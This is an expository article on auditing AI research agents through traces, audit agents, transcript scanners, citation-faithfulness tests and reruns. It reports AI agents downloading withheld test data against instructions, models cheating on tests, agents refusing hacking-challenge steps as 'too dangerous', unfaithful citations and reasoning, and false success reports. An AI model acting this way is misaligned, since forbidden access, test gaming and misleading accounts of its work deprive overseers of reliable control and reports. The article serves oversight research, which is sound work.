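The AI checker alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%, so the experts did better with its help than they or the checker had done alone. They accepted 80% of the good corrections and rejected 83% of the bad ones. They seem much better at choosing between two arguments with the evidence in front of them than at finding that evidence themselves.

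The expert and the AI gave the same answer on 80 claims, and 16 of those answers (20%) were wrong. An auditor should therefore judge a claim before reading the AI's verdict, so that disagreements can appear, and should recheck decisive claims even when the two verdicts agree.

The experiment had no group that rechecked the claims without AI, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same claims up to four times. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make, although the researchers modeled them on mistakes in real reports.

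The mix of hidden claims is a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues describe it as one supported claim for every four unsupported ones, and in the final test set 23 were supported and 120 were unsupported. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, far higher than the unaided experts did. Only 27% of the test claims without a planted error were unsupported, even though the researchers had favored risky claims when choosing them.

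So the 60.8% is a poor guide to how often an expert would be right on an ordinary report. If the experts recognized all 23 true claims, they must have caught 64 of the 120 false ones, and they would score about 87% on a report with 27% false claims. If they recognized only 12 of the true claims, they must have caught 75 of the false ones, and they would score about 55% on the same report.

The same mix could exaggerate the improvement. About five in six hidden claims were false, so experts who merely grew more suspicious each round would also have scored higher. Tests of a checker, human or AI, should count separately the false claims it catches and the true ones it rejects.

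## Using AI systems to read the full record

The trace contains the evidence for claims about the agent's own work, such as a figure it calculated or a test it reports having run. Reading the cited sources can't settle these claims. An audit agent is an AI system that receives the trace and checks claims against it.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much logs and code help a language model find flaws in papers by AI research systems. The model looked for four kinds of flaw, including test data that leaked into training and misleading measures of success. Its yes-or-no judgments were right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

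### How an audit agent checks a claim

If a report gives a classifier's accuracy as 86%, the audit agent searches the trace for that number and the code that produced it. It reads the relevant step and the steps around it to learn which data and which version of the classifier the number came from. Then it compares the recorded output with the claim, or runs the code again. It returns a verdict with a pointer, such as a file and line number, that a person can open.

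*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) warns that models reading logs sometimes report content that clearly isn't there. Requiring the model to cite the relevant lines with its verdict also reduces these false reports.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes audit agents built for a research agent of the same name, which analyzes datasets in rounds. The research agent tests one hypothesis per round by sending queries to smaller agents that write code or search the literature. After every query, the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, and it keeps every version of the code. The standard audit agent can search and read all of this but can't change it. Another version can also run code and saves its results in a separate folder so that nobody confuses them with the original work.

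Running new code can weaken a claim that the trace supports. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent found that a class it called relay genes contained unusually many possible drug targets. An audit agent helped repeat the analysis with an independent list of targets, then adjusted for how thoroughly each gene had been annotated, which the original run hadn't done. After the adjustment, only the association with small-molecule drugs held.

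*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor that reads code and runs it, since reading alone can't show whether the code produced the reported figures. The auditor may repair a broken file path but may not change the method. Missing files often prevent a full audit. Of 188 repositories from one automated research project, 92 lacked something necessary, usually a dataset or a trained model.

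### Fifty claims, half of them altered

Queen and colleagues tested auditors on planted errors. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars, whose brightness changes over time, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. Some alterations inflated a number or a sample size, while others removed a caveat or described a validation test that never took place. They did this with five different selections of 25 claims, and repeated the procedure for reports on the same task by Kosmos and by an ordinary coding agent.

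The auditor marked each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as flagging it. The score was F1, which combines two rates:

- Precision = altered claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged
- Recall = altered claims flagged ÷ all altered claims
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged an F1 of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's trace. For comparison, an auditor that flags 24 of the 25 altered claims and one sound claim has a precision and a recall of 0.96, and so an F1 of 0.96. GPT-5.6-Sol scored lower on the traces from Kosmos and the coding agent, and the accuracy of two other GPT-5.6 models fell further on those traces.

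With the report alone, GPT-5.6-Sol's F1 was 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. A low F1 can come from caution rather than wrong answers, because an auditor without a trace often has good reason to answer "uncertain", which earned no credit. An auditor that flagged four altered claims and no others would have an F1 of only 0.28. Flagging all 50 claims without checking any would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

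Some alterations got past the auditor even when it had the trace:

| Trace | Alteration | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Data coverage in one color band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In a second file that the summary pointed to |
| Kosmos | Confusion between two rare classes cut from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In notebook output, not the main results table |
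| Coding agent | Scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed several versions of the model |
| Coding agent | Warning removed about using the same data to choose a model and to test it | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |

In all four cases the trace contained the evidence, but the auditor had to find it and connect it to the claim. Rasheed and colleagues propose provenance graphs that would record such connections in advance.

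Better organization may not explain all of DiscoveryAgent's lead. Its own developers ran the test, and the claims differed between systems. To check whether some alterations were easier to spot, Queen and colleagues had language models rate the difficulty of each one without showing them which system it came from. DiscoveryAgent kept its lead among alterations of similar difficulty. But its run had only 38 queries, so the result may not hold for a run with millions of messages.

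### Reviewers with and without an audit agent

A second experiment tested whether audit agents help people find errors. Queen and colleagues used AI to write a paper about a partly completed DiscoveryAgent run on protein mutations. They planted 36 errors in the paper, leaving out candidate errors that were obvious or almost impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to look for mistakes. All had the paper and the code, and four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

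| | Paper and code only | With audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported mistakes that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

An average of 0.25 means the four unaided reviewers found one planted error in total. With such small groups, the fourteenfold difference is a very imprecise estimate. The comparison also favors the audit agent, because the unaided reviewers could not use AI tools. An ordinary coding assistant with access to the same files might have given them much of the same benefit.

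Even with an audit agent, reviewers found only about a tenth of the planted errors in an hour. Their other 19 reports could be false alarms or real flaws in the original work, since the score counted only matches with planted errors.

In one session, the audit agent flagged an error, and a reviewer disputed it by pointing to a figure in the paper. The agent then withdrew the objection because the two numbers measured different things. A reviewer should still check the evidence before accepting a withdrawal, because a model that yields too easily could drop a real error.

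### How an audit found a forbidden download

The protein run also produced a real violation. DiscoveryAgent had to predict how mutations change what a protein does, and the researchers withheld measurements for 140,810 mutations as test data, which they told it not to obtain. An audit agent traced some stored predictions back to a download of that data and identified the round in which it happened.

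In response, Queen and colleagues restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked known sources of the answers, further restricted which files the agent could reach, and resumed from round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data in this run or in a separate one that a scientist had steered. The resumed run's final model ranked third of 113 on the withheld mutations.

The checkpoint let the researchers keep five rounds of work that they would otherwise have had to repeat or distrust. But the all-clear covers only downloads that the trace recorded, so an external log of the agent's web requests would be a useful second check.

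Kosmos had the same problem in this task. Its run retrieved the test's labels and scores from the internet, so Queen and colleagues excluded it from the comparison.

### Finding where a run went wrong

An auditor often knows that an answer is wrong but not where the mistake began. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using 2,790 runs, with three models each doing 465 tasks on two kinds of agent software. They divided each run's trace into spans, stretches of work with one immediate aim, such as finding a source or checking a date. A span counts as an error if it introduces or relies on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects the answer. Failed searches and abandoned guesses don't count as errors.

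By this definition, 67.7% of the runs contained at least one error. Even among runs that reached the right answer, 36.9% contained an error, which checking answers alone would have missed. Searching took up much of the work but was relatively unlikely to introduce errors. Errors were much more likely when the agent made a decision or wrote its final answer, so those are good places for a person with limited time to start reading.

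Wang and colleagues' own auditor, DRIFT, first lists the claims the agent made. For each one, it records where the claim first appears, where the agent first relies on it, and which later spans use it. It then grades the claim's support in the trace as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Finally, it follows the poorly supported claims forward and flags the spans that treat them as settled. If an agent sees a company's name in a search result in span 3 and assumes in span 6 that this is the company it was looking for, the error begins in span 6.

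They tested DRIFT on 1,000 of the traces, comparing it with the same models reading the whole trace in one go:

| Model | F1, reading in one go | F1, with DRIFT | First error found, with DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 21.9% | 54.9% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 19.9% |

It clearly helps to track claims, but putting a model inside a general coding agent did not reliably help. DeepSeek's F1 fell to 12.1% inside Codex. Even with DRIFT, every model missed the first error at least three times out of four. On the 400 harder traces, the best result was 12%. Picking a span at random would find the first error roughly 8% of the time, since the average trace has about 12 spans.

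Newer models may do better. The test also doesn't measure false alarms on error-free runs, because all 1,000 traces contain an error. Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on the labels, but two language models proposed the candidate errors first. The experts could add others, though they may have overlooked some that both models missed.

For now, it seems sensible to start at a flagged span and read backward to find where the agent got each assumption.

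### Searching many transcripts at once

An audit agent starts from a claim, but an auditor may also want to know how often something happened across a whole set of runs. Docent, a tool from Transluce, lets a user describe a behavior in ordinary language. One example in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* is checking whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A model reads each transcript separately and reports whether the behavior occurred, and a later step groups the answers by cause. Docent can link its citations to the transcript.

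Inspect Scout does a similar job. The British government's AI Security Institute worked on it with Meridian Labs. Users write scanners, which process part of a transcript and return a label, a count or a score. A scanner can match fixed phrases or ask a language model about the text. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the American center CAISI reports that it has used AI-based transcript tools to find cases of models cheating on its tests.

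Dubois and colleagues show why matching phrases is often not enough. Agents had scored surprisingly badly on a set of 40 hacking challenges, and some transcripts showed them declining steps as "too dangerous". A scanner for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those that were worded differently. The researchers replaced it with a model that sorted each transcript into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.

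Behavior can also be so strange that no one would think to search for it. In one example from *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, GPT-4o repeatedly failed a task and then began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts".

AI systems make very large traces searchable. The 130 billion output tokens of the Navier–Stokes run would divide into 130,000 pieces of a million tokens each, which many copies of a model could read in parallel. Smaller pieces help because models tend to miss things in the middle of a long text. But a copy that reads only one piece can't notice contradictions between pieces. The coding agent's failure to warn about reused data was that kind of error, since the evidence was spread over separate experiments. An auditor would therefore need a second pass to compare the findings from different pieces.

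### Testing the auditor

Before relying on an audit agent, an auditor should measure its mistakes on the kind of trace it will read. One way is to plant several types of errors and keep a list of them, as Queen and colleagues did. The number of planted errors matters, as it does when sampling claims, because an agent that catches all 20 could still be missing up to about 14% of errors like those.

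People should also label a sample by hand. Dubois and colleagues recommend including items the model did not flag, to find out what it misses. Labelers shouldn't see the model's labels before assigning their own, and more than one person should label items that require judgment.

False alarms need a separate count because they make up a larger share of the flags when errors are rare. Suppose an audit agent has a precision and a recall of 0.965 when half the claims are false, as in the DiscoveryAgent test. This means it wrongly flags about 3.5% of sound claims. At those rates, in a report with 300 claims, 15 of them false, it would flag about 14 of the false claims and 10 of the sound ones, so roughly four in ten flags would be false alarms.

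A scanner can also score well despite a gap in its instructions. The refusal scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 against human labels for whether an agent had refused. When the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed agents that gave up by calling the challenge unsolvable, which their definition didn't mention, so they added this case. After a change like that, it is best to test on fresh examples, because the old ones have already shaped the instructions. It is also best to test again after switching models, because models respond differently to the same instructions.

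It helps if the audit agent and the research agent use different models. Dubois and colleagues cite several studies in which models grading text favored their own output or that of similar models. In the test with 50 claims, Claude models planted the errors and GPT models looked for them. DiscoveryAgent may lack that separation in everyday use, since Claude models do most of the research and the audit agents normally run on Anthropic's software.

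A second auditor adds less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If two auditors each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors will get past both. If half of each auditor's misses are the same, 5% will. Testing both auditors on hand-labeled examples can reveal this overlap, but measuring how often they agree can't, because they also agree when both miss the same error.

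### When the trace contains the same mistake

In the DiscoveryAgent test, the researchers altered the claims but not the traces, so auditors could still find the correct number or the missing caveat in the trace. Many real mistakes happen during the research itself, and then the report and the trace agree. This may partly explain why auditors scored 0.965 on planted errors but only about 0.55 on the real ones in Wang and colleagues' traces, although the models and tasks also differed.

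Queen and colleagues state that their scores measure how well auditors find errors in traces, not whether the science is correct. In Mitchener and colleagues' evaluation, experts judged about 79% of Kosmos's statements accurate, but some of the inaccurate ones would match the trace. In the study of cooled mice, for instance, an audit agent could confirm both of Kosmos's percentages without checking whether the difference between them was meaningful.

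Audits sometimes catch mistakes of this kind. In the study of immune cells, one revealed that DiscoveryAgent had identified paralogs (genes descended from a common ancestral gene) by the first letters of their names, so it treated every gene whose name begins with "CD" as one family. This undermined that round's conclusion. Checking the code's output against the report would not have exposed the error, because the code did what the agent intended. Finding it required asking whether the method made biological sense.

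## Testing whether the record shows how the answer was reached

A complete trace can show that a research agent opened a paper before citing it. Even if the paper fully supports the claim, it may have had no effect on the answer. The answer may have come from the model's training, with the citation added afterward, or the model's written reasoning may omit what determined the answer. Rasheed and colleagues point out that repeating the logged steps doesn't settle this, because the model may choose differently the next time and the log doesn't record why. If a company releases only a summary, outsiders can't investigate at all.

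### A narration is not a trace

OpenAI published "a model's narration of its thinking process" with each of the ten mathematical results it released in August 2026. A narration is a text that a model wrote about the run, whereas software stores a trace during the run itself. The announcement doesn't explain which model wrote the narrations, when, or from what material. A narration based on the stored run could be an accurate digest of it. If it was based on the finished proof instead, it would be just as orderly, but it would describe a plausible route to the result, which may not be the one the model took.

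Suppose a narration describes how the model tried an averaging argument, found that it lost a factor of two, and switched to another method. An auditor with only the narration can judge whether this account makes mathematical sense, but would need the trace to check whether the model tried the averaging argument before switching.

File size can't have been the obstacle to releasing more. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its Sol model's prices. That means far fewer tokens than in the Navier–Stokes run, and even that run's output would fit on one hard drive. The narrations may still help a mathematician who wants to understand the ideas.

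### Correct citations and faithful ones

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement. For the citation to be faithful, the system must also have retrieved the document, and the document must have causally affected the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a page that agrees. If the system took the answer from the page, the citation is faithful. If it already had the answer from training and then looked for a page that matched, the citation is still correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and link in both cases.

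A source can also shape the answer without being cited. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an agent that gave a percentage that didn't appear in the source it cited. The agent had taken the figure from a LinkedIn post and an article by the accounting firm PwC, and cited neither. An auditor who had only the report might have concluded that the agent had invented the figure.

An AI system can reach a correct verdict but give citations that can't explain it. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Gemma 3 4B, a claim about how reactive oxygen molecules activate a protein in dying neurons. Given slightly different search results, one run cited a sentence about cells recycling their own parts and another cited one about sensing the size of microbes. Neither sentence supports the claim, yet both runs correctly judged that the literature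 does. The model did use the documents to some extent, because when the researchers removed all titles and abstracts, every run that used the original prompt ended in "not enough information".

### Which pages did the agent open?

The easiest test is to compare the report's links with the pages the agent opened. A page may appear in search results without the agent inspecting it, and *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) makes this distinction in its audit method.

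Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, made this comparison for reports on four sets of research questions:

| System | Cited links opened, largest set | Range across the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 217 of 294 (74%) | 29–74% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 169 of 611 (28%) | 16–30% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 95 of 496 (19%) | 9–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 of 1,458 (2%) | 1–4% |
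| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 1,277 (1%) | 0–2% |
| DR Tulu | 5 of 1,082 (0.5%) | 0–0.5% |

They could not test Gemini Deep Research, because its programming interface returns only the report and its links.

An unopened page may still have supplied the claim, since search tools return excerpts. Luna's excerpts had a median length of 585 characters, which is enough for a number but often not for the conditions attached to it. The Claude figures count only full-page downloads. Anthropic encrypts its search results, so outsiders can't tell how much of each page the model received through them. By contrast, QUEST opens many pages, but a separate model reads them and passes on extracts.

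Reading more seems to help. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna the full text of the documents it had cited and told it to keep its conclusions within the evidence. The share of its main claims that materially overstated the evidence fell from 29% to 12%. For Sonnet 5, it fell from 61% to 25%. Providing the full text without the instruction helped much less.

An auditor doing this comparison should count different addresses for the same document, such as the abstract and PDF pages of a preprint, as one. In OpenAI's records, counting only the "open page" entries would have missed about three-quarters of the openings, because the text of an opened page can appear inside the results of another call.

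An auditor can sometimes spot a possible problem from the totals alone. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that in half of the queries it studied, the report cited more references than the number of relevant publications the deep search had retrieved.

### Did the claim come before the source?

The next test is to find where the claim first appears in the trace. If an agent searches for "semaglutide 40% cheaper in Country A" before 40% has appeared on any page it has read, the figure came from the model, and the search could at most have checked it.

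*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model in that analysis, in more than half of the queries this information came from the model itself rather than from anything it had retrieved, and the share passed 60% later in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

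Starting from a guess isn't a fault, since scientists do it too, and the agent may have been ready to drop the guess. The order of events also can't show what caused the answer. If the provider hides the reasoning, the model may have settled on a claim well before the claim appears in the visible trace.

An auditor can also ask the same model the question several times without search. MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of a set of difficult web-search questions this way in at least one of four attempts. A correct answer without search shows that the model could have produced the claim from memory, but doesn't prove that it did so in the original run.

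### Removing the source

To find out whether a source mattered, the auditor has to change it and run the agent again. Take the invented claim that semaglutide costs 40% less in Country A than in Country B, which the agent calculated from prices of 90 and 150. To test the price list for Country B, the auditor would:

1. Restore the checkpoint from just before the agent's search returned that list.
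2. Delete the list from the saved search results and pages, along with any excerpts from it.
3. Run the agent forward ten times, and another ten times with nothing deleted.

The unchanged runs are necessary because answers and citations vary even when nothing is changed. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 write its final answer twice from the same stored search. In 15% of cases, it cited a given page in one answer but not the other. Suppose the 40% claim appears in nine of the ten unchanged runs.

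| Without the price list | What it means |
|---|---|
| The claim appears about as often, and another saved page gives the price as 150 | The agent didn't need this list |
| The claim appears about as often, and no saved page gives the price | The model probably supplied the price from memory |
| The agent gives 25% instead | It used the discounted price of 120 from the hospital buyers' report, so the list had determined which price it used |
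| The agent reports that it can't find a price | It needed the list, either to learn the price or to confirm a guess |
| The claim appears in six runs | Ten runs are too few to tell |

Restoring the agent to a checkpoint from before it read the page matters as much as deleting the page. Yi and colleagues tested an agent that chose which drug candidates should undergo a heart-safety test. Faulty predictions had changed 39 of its decisions. Correcting the prediction file after the agent had read it reversed none of them, because the old numbers were still in its working history. Restoring the agent to the point before it read the file and then supplying correct numbers reversed all 39.

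The fourth outcome is the easiest to misread. *LiveBrowseComp* also tested agents that could search but had no documents supporting the right answer. On average, six models answered 26.1% of questions correctly without search and only 6.2% with this search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The agents evidently lost answers they could have given from memory, perhaps because misleading pages led them to other answers. So removing a source can stop an agent from giving an answer even when the answer didn't come from that source.

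Removing a page can also change the rest of the search. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), the agent writes each query from everything it has read and reasoned so far, so removing one early page may lead it to different sources.

### Altering the source

Changing a fact in the source usually gives a clearer result than deleting it. If the auditor changes the price in Country B from 150 to 180 wherever it appears, an agent that uses the page should report that semaglutide costs 50% less instead of 40% less. If the agent still reports 40%, it either remembered the original price or found a copy the auditor missed. The auditor has to run this test on saved pages, because the live web would still contain the true price.

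In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this on a large scale with six small open models. They gave each model 800 factual questions with five retrieved passages, changed a number in the passages (usually a date) that also appeared in the answer, and asked again. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model repeated "June 29, 1967" and cited them. But when the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model gave the true date, 1037, and cited two passages that contradicted it.

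Among cases with a clear result, the models answered from memory 1.2% to 15.7% of the time. The four larger models included a citation in 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as in answers taken from the passages. A citation therefore did not indicate that the model had used the source.

These rates depend on how large the change is. Moving dates by two to five years gave rates of 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models tested that way, while moving them by more than a century gave 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date shows good judgment, so the small changes are the fairer test. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues forgot to change the passages' titles, so models could still read the true date. Fixing this cut one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

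A model's ability to answer a question without passages did not reliably indicate whether it used them when they were provided. One model could produce 220 of the original answers without any passages, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

All six models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, far below today's leading systems. In about a quarter of the largest model's cases, its answer gave the planted date but added that the source looked wrong. Larger models will probably flag the source more often, so an auditor should keep the change to the source small and plausible.

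Abbas and colleagues also tried to catch the memory-based answers with software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That can't be the whole explanation, because the altered passages contradicted those answers, and a good checker should have detected the contradiction. But their conclusion holds for ordinary reports, whose sources are unaltered, because even a perfect checker will pass a remembered answer that agrees with its cited source.

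### Citations that follow matching words

Another experiment leaves the true source unchanged and tries to get the model to cite a different document. Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model built to cite documents, and added them to another document. When they repeated the question, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it was a random one, and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

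*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on a set drawn from the wider web.

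The comparison showed that a high citation rate can be misleading on its own. When the planted words went into a passage that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited the passage every time without them. Wallat and colleagues had reported 55% for a similar condition, without such a comparison.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points, but not one of two or three.

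This method shows that a model may pick its citation by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model could have learned about Ledger from the right article and then attached the wrong number. Layout can also influence which page a model cites. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair, either as plain prose or with headings and lists. GPT-5.4 cited the rewritten page an average of 2.69 times per answer when it was plain prose and 3.12 times when it had headings and lists.

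### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

The best-known test of written reasoning uses hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning supported the answer but left out the hint that had changed it.

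In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared the probe with stopping the model early to make it answer, and with having another model read the text so far. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probe could identify the answer far earlier than the other model could. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy, so a lot of the later text had little effect on the answer.

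On difficult multi-step questions, the same method saved at most 30%, and Boppana and colleagues describe the reasoning there as genuine. Backtracking and sudden insights appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) takes the skeptical view that reasoning happens in the model's hidden computation, not in the text it writes. On this view, the text is a plausible story, and an auditor may mistake it for an explanation because it reads well. Others consider the text incomplete but informative. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, repeated the hint test with hints that took substantial work to use, and the models almost always wrote that work down. Another reply is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning every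 influence, just as a person's honest account of a decision leaves things out.

The evidence favors the second view for hard problems, where a model needs the written steps, and the skeptical view for questions it can answer from memory. Research reports involve both kinds of question. In either case, an auditor can treat what the agent wrote in its reasoning as a lead, but should conclude little from what it left out. For example, if the agent wrote that it dropped the hospital buyers' report because the user wanted list prices, the auditor can check the user's instruction. But the agent may have weighed the report even if its reasoning never mentions it.

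### What an auditor can settle either way

Most audit questions don't depend on this dispute. Lean can check a theorem, and anyone can rerun the calculation or check whether the price list gives 150. A server log can show whether the agent downloaded forbidden data, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reasoning.

The dispute matters when someone asks why the agent rejected a source, whether an idea was its own, or whether it discovered an answer or confirmed one it already had. That last question affects how far to trust the agent on an unfamiliar subject. *LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days, which models could hardly have learned in training. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, GPT-5.4 answered 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on the older set, which people found about equally hard. An agent's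 success on well-known topics therefore probably overstates how well it can find something new.

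## Running the search again

Besides the removal tests above, which repeat part of a run with something changed, an auditor can repeat the work unchanged to see whether it leads to the same result. People use "reproduction" for three ways of doing this. A replay steps through the stored run using its saved inputs and outputs. A rerun gives the system the same task and lets it search again. In an independent derivation, another system or person works on the question without following the original run.

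Suppose a report claims that semaglutide costs 40% less in Country A. An auditor would replay the analysis by opening the saved price lists and running the saved script, or rerun the search by sending the original prompt to the same agent. A health economist who hasn't seen the report could derive the result independently by looking up the prices.

| | If the results agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
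| Replay | The report matches its record | The record is incomplete, or someone changed it or the report |
| Rerun | The result probably doesn't depend on one lucky search | Chance, or a change in the model or the web, affects the result |
| Independent derivation | The result is more likely to be right | At least one result is wrong, or the two answer different questions |

A replay is cheap but repeats every mistake in the original. If the agent misread the price list, the replay will produce 40% again.

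A rerun can repeat the original run's mistakes. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated investment data and asked whether they could forecast returns better than the historical average. In 110 datasets, there was no signal to find. The agents still reported success in 16–44% of them, depending on the agent, while a standard statistical test made that mistake in 8%. GPT-6.1 Terra had the highest rate, 44%. If its mistakes were independent between runs, three runs on the same data would all agree only about a quarter of the time. On the 20 signal-free datasets that Liu repeated, they agreed 70% of the time. The model apparently tends to repeat its mistakes on the same data, so agreement between reruns is weak evidence that a result is right.

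An independent derivation is stronger evidence because it is less likely to share those mistakes, but it can make its own. Liu also ran a fixed test of the agents' forecasts on data the agents had never seen. The test cut false alarms to 5% or less, but it detected only 25–28% of the strongest real signals in the commercial agents' datasets. When a strict check fails to confirm a result, it may have missed a real effect.

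The second person to run the search also has to be independent in practice. Van den Essen's route to the Jacobian counterexample doesn't count as an independent search, because it started from the finished map.

### Why a second run differs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of zero it should always choose the most likely token, yet commercial services still return different text for the same prompt.

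Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how rounding can make a model give different replies to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A reply can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

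The lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

That difference is harmless in a chatbot's reply, but a research agent turns its words into search queries. One changed word can bring up different pages, which then influence the next query.

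Search engines add their own variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports a test that sent 100 queries to Google twice. On average, the two lists of ten results had 7.67 in common when the repeat followed almost immediately and 6.01 when it came a week later.

Over longer periods, publishers edit or delete pages, and companies retire models or replace them under the same name. Liu could get two of OpenAI's models only under names with no version date. Liu reran the original task alongside later experiments to check for unannounced changes. The false-alarm rates were 20% and 41%, close to the earlier 16% and 44%, so any change was probably small.

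The prompt has to be identical as well. In another of Liu's experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol reported success on 38% of datasets when given neutral instructions. Telling it in one extra sentence that earlier research had found a real signal raised the rate to 59%, and a discouraging sentence lowered it to 19%.

Over a few days, chance seems to matter much more than changes to the web. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put consumer questions to four AI search services and compared the cited sources using Jaccard similarity:

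Jaccard similarity = items in both lists ÷ items in either list

Waiting a day before repeating a search made almost no difference. Average similarity was 0.34–0.42 from one day to the next, depending on the subject, and 0.32–0.43 for repeats within 24 hours. Waiting months probably matters more. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches about two months apart, and even ordinary web search, the most stable kind it tested, had a similarity of only 0.45.

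### How much sources and conclusions vary

Deep research agents can be far less consistent than this. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's agent the same cybersecurity question ten times on one day in April 2026. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, and a typical pair of reports shared only about two, a similarity of just over 0.01.

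The reports agreed somewhat more on content than on sources. Each mentioned about 162 companies, products, hacking groups and other named items, and a typical pair shared about 35 of them (a similarity of 0.12). Agreement was highest for hacking groups and countries, which have relatively few well-known names, and close to zero for security products and techniques. These results come from only one question, and the true overlap in sources may be higher because the same document can have several addresses.

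Answers to specific questions also vary between runs. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 20 difficult questions for *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*. The table compares their result with those from *DR Tulu* and Liu.

| Agent and task | Runs per question | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues' agent, 20 search questions | 10 | 62% |
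| GPT-4.1 with search, 300 questions (*DR Tulu*) | 2 | 29% |
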